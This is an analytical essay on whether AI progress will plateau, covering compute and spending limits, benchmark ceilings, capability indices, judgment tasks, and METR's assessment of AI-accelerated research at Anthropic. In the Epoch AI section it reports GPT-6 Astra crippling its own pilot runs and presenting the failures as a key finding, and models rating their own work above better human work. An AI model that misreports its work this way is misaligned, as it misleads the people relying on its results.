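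They then applied this to OpenAI's own spending projection, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years, because models reach that level later and more of the progress toward it happens after the slowdown.

The forecast depends on the assumption that compute limits research. The model rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own methods so quickly that progress no longer needs more chips. Adding human researchers to the equation changes the result little, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

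The evidence for a constant ε is weaker. Whitfill and colleagues tested it on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with several sizes trained using the same methods. A straight line fitted well on logarithmic scales, but the largest models fell slightly below it. If that bend is real, delays would be longer, with a one-week horizon coming seven years late instead of two.

The forecast's dates are outdated because it started from a seven-month doubling time, and horizons now double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, AI would go from its present horizon of 27 hours to a 40-hour working week in about two months and a 167-hour working month in about September 2027. Both dates fall before OpenAI's projected slowdown, so the slowdown could not delay either. The acceleration is also a problem for the model. Horizon growth nearly doubled in rate with no sign that compute growth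 did, so the two are evidently not proportional from year to year.

The model's main idea could still be right over longer periods. If compute growth halved in 2028 and horizon growth halved with it, the doubling time would go from 3.6 months back to about seven. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicted a milder effect, in which limits on compute would slow horizon growth somewhat but companies would partly make up for it by investing more in better methods.

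### How long spending can keep growing

The four largest investors, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, spent about $410 billion on data centres and other capital investment in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The plans Fortune reported in October 2026 total about $740 billion for this year, 1.8 times as much. The table projects spending forward at the same yearly growth rate. It assumes that US GDP is $33 trillion in 2026, in line with Epoch AI's estimate that $1 trillion is about 3% of GDP, and that it grows 5% a year including inflation.

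| Year | Spending by the four companies | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $740 billion | 2.2% |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | 3.9% |
| 2028 | $2.4 trillion | 6.6% |
| 2029 | $4.4 trillion | 11.4% |

For comparison, all American businesses now invest roughly 14% of GDP in buildings, equipment and software. The companies also build in other countries, so the US economy is only a reference point. But growth of 80% a year is very unlikely to last beyond 2028 unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

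The companies are already running short of their own cash. Alphabet's free cash flow, the money its operations bring in minus its capital spending, was minus $5.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, its first negative figure in at least a decade (The News International, *Alphabet shares fall as AI spending forecast climbs to $205bn*, 2026). Meta's turned negative in the third quarter, and its share price fell sharply despite good earnings (Phillips, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, 2026). By the end of October, the five biggest technology companies together were spending more on AI than their operations brought in (Ehsan, *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In From Operations*, 2026).

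A company with negative cash flow can keep building by borrowing, selling shares or renting from someone else who borrows, and profitable companies like these can do so for years. But investors then have more say in how much the company builds, and they can change their minds within weeks.

AI revenue has so far grown fast enough to keep investors interested. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. After a case study of the company, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. Anthropic's spending on compute had reached nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter. But three more years of fourfold annual growth would bring that to about $2.5 trillion, and its revenue would have to grow on the same scale.

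Compute would keep growing for some time even if spending stopped rising. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute has just tripled in a year, as it did in 2025, and annual spending on chips then stays flat. At the recent rate of improvement, a dollar buys 49% more computing power each year. If nobody retires old chips, the stock doubles in the first year, grows by 74% in the second and 63% in the third, and its growth slowly approaches 49% a year. You similarly sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, but he considers the present growth in compute unsustainable "unless the world fundamentally changes soon".

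### The warning of 2020

Researchers have predicted before that the cost of computing would soon hold AI back. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) compared the compute used by systems in 1,058 research papers with how well those systems performed. On ImageNet, a standard test in which programs classify photographs, the compute needed rose with about the ninth power of performance, so doubling performance would take about 500 times as much compute.

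Thompson and colleagues extended these trends to estimate the cost of further progress. The best systems misclassified 11.5% of the ImageNet photographs. On the more favourable of their two curves, cutting that to 5% would cost about $100 billion, and cutting it to 1% would cost 10^20 dollars, about a million times the annual output of the world economy. They called progress along these lines "economically, technically, and environmentally unsustainable" and concluded that deep learning would need far more efficient methods or would have to be replaced by other kinds of machine learning. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gave a similar warning about relying on ever more compute.

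Deep learning did not slow down. Training compute had grown about 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because companies spent more, and it kept growing at least that fast. The $100 billion that looked prohibitive in 2020 is about half of what Alphabet alone plans to invest in 2026. Thompson and colleagues made the same mistake as the forecasters of solar power. They assumed that nobody would pay so much for a slightly better photograph classifier, but companies ended up paying for general-purpose systems with more than a billion users.

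The other half of their argument holds up better. They said that progress would need more efficient methods, and methods did become more efficient. Their data suggested that three years of better methods gave about the same gain as ten times the compute, or about 2.2-fold a year. Later estimates are higher, including about 3.5-fold a year from Whitfill and colleagues, with a wide interval from roughly 2 to 37. The failure of the 2020 warning is also weaker evidence against today's version than it seems, because spending had more room to grow then. In 2020 the largest training runs cost millions of dollars, so spending could grow 10,000-fold before it reached tens of billions. Annual spending is now almost $1 trillion and can't grow even 100-fold, because that would be close to the output of the whole world.

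### Can better methods make up the difference?

Limits on supply give the sceptics a much stronger case than a curve fitted to past scores, and one that doesn't require guessing where the ceiling on ability lies. Compute has been growing faster than chip production, and chip production faster than the economy. Neither can go on for long, so the growth of compute must slow within a few years. If progress depends on effective compute, it must slow as well, unless methods start to improve faster than they do now.

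But it concludes that progress will slow, and how much depends on whether better methods themselves need growing compute. The table shows both possibilities, assuming that today's 3.6-month doubling time comes from compute growing fivefold a year and methods improving threefold, and that horizons grow in proportion to the logarithmic growth of the two combined.

| Growth of compute per year | Doubling time if methods keep improving threefold a year | Doubling time if methods slow down along with compute |
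|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| 3-fold | 4.4 months | 5.3 months |
| 2.5-fold | 4.8 months | 6.3 months |
| 1.5-fold | 6.5 months | 14 months |
| None | 8.9 months | Keeps lengthening |

If compute grew only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.5-fold a year, horizons would still double about every 6 to 14 months. Both rates are slow compared with today's, but neither is a near plateau. Even in the bottom right cell, progress continues as long as researchers find new ideas with the compute they already have.

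People who expect fast progress to continue can point to large recent gains in efficiency, such as Magic's fiftyfold saving in pretraining compute. A gain of that size would make up for several years of slower growth in compute. (Cheaper methods also help small developers to catch up with large ones, a subject that Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson have studied.)

The sceptics reply that researchers find better methods by running experiments. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to training the models it released. Some methods improve results only at large scale, so companies have to test them in large, expensive runs. Thompson and colleagues suggested in 2020 that better algorithms might require more computing power, and Epoch AI expects slower growth in compute to make new methods harder to find.

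The record doesn't fit either column exactly. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, yet its pretraining loss hardly fell, so growing compute was not enough to produce better methods. Magic found a large improvement with far less compute than the leading companies. But all of these results come from a period when compute was growing quickly, and nobody has seen how fast methods improve when it isn't. AI systems that take over more of the research could also change that rate by choosing better experiments or getting more out of each one. The right-hand column is probably too pessimistic for the first few years of a slowdown, when researchers can still try ideas they haven't had time for, and closer to the truth after that.

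A slowdown caused by a lack of funding would take a while to show. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so most of the compute that will come into use in 2027 and 2028 is already under construction. If investors cut funding next year, the largest effect on new models would probably come in 2029 or later.

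## Benchmark scores that reach their ceiling

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that each new model attempts. Almost any benchmark scored from 0 to 100% produces an S-curve, even when improvement in the underlying ability never slows. This could mislead the many people who will look to benchmark scores for signs that AI progress is slowing. Combining many tests into one scale avoids the ceiling, but nobody can show that a point represents the same amount of ability everywhere on that scale. A complete stop in progress would still be visible, and the most likely place for one at present is work that calls for judgment.

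### Why scores flatten

The questions in a test differ in difficulty, and a model mostly answers those within its reach. As models improve, they first pick up the few easy questions, then the many of middling difficulty, and finally the few hard ones. The logistic curve is a common way to describe this:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(C − D)))

C is the model's ability and D is the test's difficulty, so a model scores 50% when the two are equal. The table shows two series of models that start two units below the test's difficulty. In one, ability rises by one unit every year. In the other, it rises by one unit in the first year and by half a unit more each year after that.

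| Year | Score with steady gains in ability | Score with accelerating gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 50% | 62% |
| 3 | 73% | 92% |
| 4 | 88% | 99% |
| 5 | 95% | Almost 100% |

The score in the last column rises 30 points in the third year and only 7 in the fourth, although ability rises more in the fourth. A score that stalls at 60% on sound questions is much better evidence of a plateau, because it still had room to rise.

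MMLU, a multiple-choice test of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, went through most of this curve in four years. These are the developers' published scores, rounded:

| Model | Date | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 44% |
| Gopher | December 2021 | 60% |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 68% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 86% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 89% |
| o1 | Late 2024 | 92% |

Progress appears to level off in 2023 when measured by MMLU alone, but not when measured by the ECI, which combines many benchmarks. MMLU scores rose by 3 points from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and by another 3 from GPT-4o to o1. Epoch AI found that ECI scores rose by about 3 points and then by 14 over the same two steps.

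Faulty questions lower the ceiling further. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, rechecked several thousand questions by hand and estimated that about 6.5% had errors, such as a wrong answer in the key. A model that answered every question correctly would be marked wrong on most of those. If it matched the faulty key a quarter of the time by luck, it would score about 95%. Measured against that ceiling, GPT-4o at 89% had 6 points left to gain and o1 at 92% had 3, so a 3-point rise halved the number of avoidable mistakes. A score above 95% could mean that a model had memorised wrong answers.

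METR's time horizons avoid this cap only while METR has tasks that the best models still fail. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the best models had nearly saturated even the larger task set from January.

### Small gains in accuracy and long tasks

Near the top of a test, a tiny gain can make a big difference to what a model can do. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Suppose that a task has n steps, that a model gets each step right with probability p, and that a single mistake ruins the task. The model then succeeds with probability p^n. Setting this to one half gives the length of task that the model finishes half the time:

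n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps in a task finished half the time | Steps in a task finished nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a test of single steps, but makes the tasks a model can complete ten times as long. When errors are rare, the task length n is close to 0.69/(1 − p), where p is the accuracy per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length. On this model, task length grows exponentially as long as developers keep cutting the error rate by the same proportion in each period.

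The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one, but real models do correct some. A model that makes a mistake every hundred steps but repairs nine mistakes in ten would do about as well as one that is 99.9% accurate and repairs none. Task length could therefore grow tenfold with no change in single-step accuracy. But Sinha and colleagues found that models made more mistakes when their context already contained their own earlier ones. Step-by-step reasoning reduced this effect.

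The assumption of independence also conflicts with Nguyen and Fithian's finding that a model's repeated attempts at one of METR's tasks mostly had the same result. If failures were random slips, a model would often pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Many failures probably come from particular steps that the model can't do, and making fewer slips elsewhere doesn't help with those.

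The argument also depends on error rates continuing to fall. If, for example, ambiguous instructions kept the rate from falling below 0.05% per step, task length would level off at about 1,400 steps. A plateau is therefore still possible under the formula, even though a flat score near 100% is not evidence of one.

### One scale from many tests

The ECI avoids the ceiling of any single test by linking easy benchmarks to hard ones. It uses the formula above with one addition, a number α for how sharply each benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones:

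score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Epoch AI fits C, D and α to the known scores of many models on many benchmarks. Suppose that two tests both have an α of 1 and that one is four units harder than the other. A one-unit gain in ability that raises a model's score from 88% to 95% on the easier test should raise its score from 12% to 27% on the harder one. Epoch AI can estimate the difference in difficulty between the tests from models that have taken both.

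Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best score rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Since September 2024, reasoning models have raised the record by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A single number doesn't show how a model's scores differ between subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the model 166 overall and 170 in mathematics, but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167.

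Epoch AI based its April 2026 finding of a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and the coding test WeirdML. It fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the results up to a certain date, checked the curve's predictions against the next six months of results, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. Ge and colleagues did not test their S-curve this way.

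On three of the measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several curves that bend upwards did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. WeirdML was the exception, but its data covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed a change.

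The timing also doesn't exactly match the release of reasoning models. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score became 90% faster in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Growth in time horizons became 40% faster in October. Either the estimated dates are imprecise or something besides reasoning contributed.

None of the eight curves in Epoch AI's comparison has a ceiling, and the five smooth ones can bend only upwards, so a slowdown could have appeared only as a second straight line with a gentler slope. The comparison is good evidence that progress on three measures had sped up by early 2026, but Epoch AI did not design it to detect the point where an S-curve starts to flatten.

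### Do the units mean anything?

A more basic objection to all these trends, including the accelerating ones, is that there is no scale for AI ability on which every unit is the same amount. Temperature has such a scale, since a rise from 10 to 20 °C is as large as one from 20 to 30 °C. Without a scale like this for AI ability, one cannot call progress exponential, steady or flattening.

Test scores, the ECI and time horizons mostly rank models in the same order. Stretching a scale can change the shape of a trend without changing the ranking. Largely the same models improve roughly linearly on the ECI and exponentially when METR measures their time horizons in hours, so neither shape is a fact about ability itself.

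Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 5 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, had one of about 12. If ability were proportional to hours, AI would have gained more ability in those ten weeks than in its whole previous history. Using the logarithm of the horizon avoids this strange result, but it treats every tenfold increase as an equal step, and Nguyen and Fithian found that these steps are not equally hard.

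The ECI's units come from the logistic formula. A different curve of the same general shape might fit the scores about as well but would space the models differently. Two versions of the index can also show different rates of progress. Anthropic's version is within two points of Epoch AI's for several models from 2024 and early 2025, but it scores Claude Fable 5 at 170 instead of 162. Progress from o3 to Fable 5 was therefore 21 points on Anthropic's scale and 15 on Epoch AI's.

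The 2024 speed-up could come partly from the tests themselves. Benchmark designers released many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning at about that time. If these separate models more sharply than older tests do, and the formula doesn't fully correct for it, the same improvement in ability will produce a larger rise in the index. METR's set also combines two kinds of task, very short ones and much longer ones, and the best models were moving from the first to the second in the same period. The three measures that sped up together may therefore share a flaw instead of confirming one another. WeirdML, a single test, showed no speed-up, which fits this explanation but is weak support because there is little early WeirdML data. The explanation remains a conjecture.

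Without equal units, a model that does better than its predecessor on nearly every test is still more capable, even if nobody can say by how much. Forecasts can also refer to the measure itself. For example, the prediction that "the best time horizon will pass 100 hours by the end of 2027" can turn out to be wrong.

If ability stopped changing completely, every sound measure of it would stop changing too, however unevenly its units were spaced. Observers could therefore recognise a near plateau, or the flat years before a new paradigm, without agreeing on a scale, provided that the tests could still register higher ability. They could not distinguish slow growth from continued acceleration without agreeing on a scale, so anyone who forecasts either one has to name the measure.

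### Tests of judgment

If part of AI progress is already levelling off, it is most likely in work that has no answer key. METR's November 2026 update included two such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. METR (2026) had already tested Claude Opus 5.5 on a collection of rated conceptual arguments in September.

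Models' judgment may still be improving despite these results. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Presumably the bar is lower than what METR's staff would want to use, or the two findings would conflict. Just as a test score stops rising at its ceiling, a count of useful designs stays at zero until models are good enough, however much they improve before that. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

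METR saw the same unevenness within a single model. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and the tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on its ability. But on a more open-ended research task, it showed poor judgment about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most. Three months later, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1, but limited that claim to tasks whose results are easy to verify.

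In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI gave six models tasks that the organization's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. People graded the results by the criteria they would apply to an employee. In October the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

A score of 65% is still a fail, because Epoch AI would reject or revise work of that quality from an employee. It also doesn't mean automation is 65% complete, since models may have met the easier criteria first. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Extra speed or knowledge doesn't make up for a mistake like that if nobody notices it.

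The threshold also affects when better models start to matter economically. A model that improves from 65% to 90% still needs someone to find and fix its errors, whereas one that reaches 100% can take over the task. Ability can therefore rise for a long time with little economic effect, then start to affect the economy quickly without rising any faster than before.

In November, Epoch AI published another round of tests, with six models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on the ECI. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own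 work to better work by people, which makes it risky to let models grade such tasks.

It isn't clear exactly where models become weak. A common explanation is that they do best when software can easily check the result. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested several simple properties of METR's tasks and found little or no support for any of them as an explanation. Its author attributed this mostly to the limits of the data and the method. Without a better explanation, nobody can tell from a task's description how soon AI will be able to do it.

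### What would show a plateau in judgment?

METR's and Epoch AI's results mainly show how well AI performed at one time, whereas a plateau is a trend over time. Epoch AI's two rounds of testing are too close together to establish a trend. If the rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points from one version to the next and OpenAI's gained nothing. In an earlier attempt in February, AI failed every task an Epoch AI researcher gave it, but that attempt used a different, smaller set of tasks.

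To detect a plateau, METR or Epoch AI would have to give the same tasks to each new generation of models for perhaps two years, and keep the tasks private so that developers couldn't train on them. Including human work would show how much room the models have left to improve. Graders shouldn't know whether a person or a model did the work, and they should re-mark some old work in every round to check whether their standards have drifted.

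To measure progress, a benchmark must keep the tasks that models learn to do. Epoch AI removed a chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Removing solved tasks makes sense for finding out what AI still can't do, but if testers keep replacing them with harder ones, the average score could stay near 65% for years while the models steadily improve.

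The sets would probably also have to be large. If a model passes half of 30 tasks, the standard error of its score is about 9 points, and the standard error of the difference between two such models is about 13, if their results are independent. A real gain of 10 points would usually be hard to distinguish from chance. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 5 points takes about 200 tasks, although giving every model the same tasks helps somewhat. Grading that much research work by hand is expensive, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

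The clearest sign of a plateau would be scores that stay flat, well below those of skilled people, across three or more generations of models from at least two companies. If scores on checkable tasks kept rising meanwhile, the plateau would be in judgment, not in AI as a whole. One company's flat scores would be much weaker evidence, since OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved for more than two years and then fell quickly.

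## METR's measurement of AI-driven research at Anthropic

The main argument against expecting AI to level off as airspeed did is that AI systems can do AI research, whereas aircraft never designed faster aircraft. Progress that depends on people and money slows once these stop growing fast enough. But if better AI also does more of the research, part of the research effort grows as AI improves. On 5 November 2026, METR published an outside assessment of this effect at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason.

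Other technologies have had this kind of feedback too. Engineers have long used computers to design computer chips, yet Bloom and colleagues found that chip research still became much less productive. Whether AI can avoid a slowdown depends on how strong its feedback is.

### How METR measured the pace

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. The data included scores for unreleased models, though METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development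 amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. Anthropic did supply free tokens.

The main published measure is Anthropic's capability index, AECI. METR found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval is based on one way of analysing the scores, and other ways gave values from 1.1 to 2.9.

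When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent gains look too large. It may also be because other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make them a poor comparison. Overall, METR judged the factor to be about 2, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. This judgment covers only well-specified tasks, where AI is already strongest.

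The case is weaker if it rests on public models alone. Mowshowitz accepts that someone who saw only those models could describe the record as a single jump, with Claude Mythos Preview, and an otherwise unchanged rate. In that case, growth should return to its old pace. The unreleased models' scores make this explanation much less plausible, but outsiders depend on Anthropic for those scores.

According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI's own work accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Other factors probably contributed more in late 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of forecasts from the AI Futures Project, converts METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI.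 This is close to 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 = 1.74). If the true overall speed-up were 1.4-fold, AI's part would be only 1.3-fold.

Lorica also reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The finding does not cover later years.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR writes that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details could help its competitors move faster.

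Readers can examine the AECI analysis, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks and METR's reasons for crediting most of the speed-up to AI. The redactions cover the two findings that matter most for a plateau, since they concern whether anything will soon stop the speed-up and whether it reinforces itself. Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle either question, because according to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

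Anthropic had been more cautious in public. In August it said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the same report. The central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

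Anthropic's safety policy uses the factor of 2 as a threshold. The company passes it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models as of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

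### When feedback makes growth speed up

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a standard economic model of research:

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

This is the research equation that Whitfill and colleagues used, with labour L in place of experimental compute. A is the level of software, which is higher when a given ability requires less training compute, and c is a constant. A higher λ means extra labour speeds up progress more, and a higher β means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster. If only people do the research, L grows no faster than companies can hire.

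Now suppose that AI does the research and that labour grows in proportion to A, for example because doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Then L^λ × A^(−β) becomes A^(λ − β). As software improves, growth speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows one example of each case, with a first doubling that takes 12 months.

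| Doubling of A | λ = 1, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 8.5 months | 17 months |
| 3rd | 6 months | 24 months |
| 4th | 4.2 months | 34 months |
| 5th | 3 months | 48 months |

In the middle column, software becomes 32 times better in under three years. Under the formula, it would become infinitely good after 41 months, so something the formula leaves out must limit growth before then. Genewein and colleagues likewise say that this kind of growth usually bends into an S-curve in finite systems, and that nobody knows where that would happen for automated AI research.

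The right-hand column has no ceiling either. Software is 26 times better after ten years, 86 times better after twenty and still improving. With the same start but a constant research workforce, it would be only about 9 times better after ten years. So even feedback too weak to cause acceleration makes progress faster than it would be with no feedback. But if measured ability rises with the logarithm of A, its gains shrink, because software doubles 4.7 times in the first decade and only 1.7 times in the second. Ability would still grow slowly, though after some decades that growth would be hard to tell from a plateau. Both examples hold the supply of chips constant, and more chips would add to the growth.

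Cunningham and colleagues tried to find out which case applies today. In their calibration, progress accelerates on its own if each extra point on the ECI makes AI research at least 15% more productive (a doubling every 5 points). From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimated a gain of about 9% per point since the arrival of coding agents (a doubling every 8 points). They call the calculation rough and see signs that the effect has been getting stronger. They published it in September, before METR's assessment.

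### From better models to faster progress

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might accelerate its own development, splits the feedback loop into three stages. Better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he asks how far METR's assessment should change views of each stage.

He changed his mind most about how much labour better models supply. A moderate rise in ability had led to a large rise in useful research work, much larger than he had expected. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the size of this rise from the speed-up in overall progress. Progress comes from better methods and more training compute, and METR found that compute did not cause the speed-up. If the two had contributed equally before, methods must now improve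 three times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate at which methods improve takes nine times the labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times the labour, or about ten times after allowing for the easiest ideas being used up faster.

Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about 12, but such reports are hard to trust. Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they once did, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median estimates were that AI tools made people 3 times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and METR doubted even figures of that size. Models have improved since then, which may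 partly explain why the survey's figures are lower. The tenfold figure also depends heavily on overall progress being twice as fast. If it is only 1.4 times as fast, the same calculation gives 1.8 times for methods and a little over 3 times for labour.

Davidson changed his view less on how much extra labour adds to total research effort. Some economists had argued that experiments limit AI research so tightly that more labour would hardly help. Labour has now grown much faster than compute, and progress still sped up. He thinks this rules out the strong form of the economists' argument.

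His view of how much progress a given amount of effort brings changed least. Part of the recent speed-up came from AI becoming easier to improve, for instance through RL, and not from more effort. Someone who doubts AI's contribution therefore still has to explain the acceleration. If AI labour didn't cause it, research effort must have been more productive than people thought, which also strengthens the feedback. This argument depends on progress having sped up, so people who doubt the measurement itself can still reject it.

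Davidson concludes that the evidence for continuing acceleration "doesn't feel overwhelming at all". Even if progress doesn't keep accelerating, he expects fully automating AI research would make it two to three times faster.

### Compute for experiments

The bottleneck most likely to matter later is the computing power that researchers need to test their ideas. A common formula for combining labour L with experimental compute E is:

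R = (½ L^ρ + ½ E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R is total research effort, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. As ρ approaches 0, R approaches the square root of L × E, the case Cotra assumes. If ρ is negative, extra labour can raise R only up to a limit unless compute grows too. The table keeps compute at 1 and uses ρ = −1/3 for a moderate bottleneck and ρ = −1 for a strong one.

| Labour multiplied by | Effort, labour and compute easily exchanged (ρ near 0) | Effort, moderate bottleneck | Effort, strong bottleneck |
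|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| No limit | No limit | 8 | 2 |

The columns are almost the same at three times the labour. They diverge only when AI supplies far more labour than people did, so a team that saw no bottleneck in October 2026 could still hit one in 2028. It is similarly hard to estimate the ceiling of an S-curve from its early growth.

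If methods improve in proportion to research effort, they could not have improved three times as fast under a strong bottleneck, which supports Davidson's conclusion. But METR's lower figure of 1.4 requires only a 1.8-fold rise in effort, which is what a strong bottleneck allows with ten times the labour. Whether METR's result rules out a strong bottleneck therefore depends on which of its estimates is right.

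Past data may not help much. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) fitted two versions of such a formula to figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. People did nearly all the research in those years, so the data can't show what happens when labour grows tenfold while compute grows more slowly.

The gap between labour and compute will probably widen as growth in spending on chips slows. Davidson adds that if many new methods work only in ever larger training runs, progress in methods could slow sharply once training compute stops growing. Research would continue even if a bottleneck limited the speed-up. With a strong bottleneck in the table, effort is still about twice its old level.

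Cunningham and colleagues list other candidates, including the chips that run the AI researchers, a shortage of good data, and parts of research that still need human judgment. AI could also become very good at narrow optimisation problems without getting much better at other work. In METR's note on the paper (2026), two of its authors say that any of these could make an acceleration fizzle out, but that there is no overwhelming evidence for any of them. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

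### Forecasts of automation

METR's assessment surprised several forecasters. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Even the most aggressive forecast from the AI Futures Project's model, made less than three months earlier, put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November below 4%. A result that unexpected is a good reason to revise a model and to check the measurement, though outsiders can only partly check it.

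After revising their model, Lifland and colleagues now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development by much. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The most optimistic forecaster in the group had previously given a 50% chance of reaching this point before 2029. The group also sees a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

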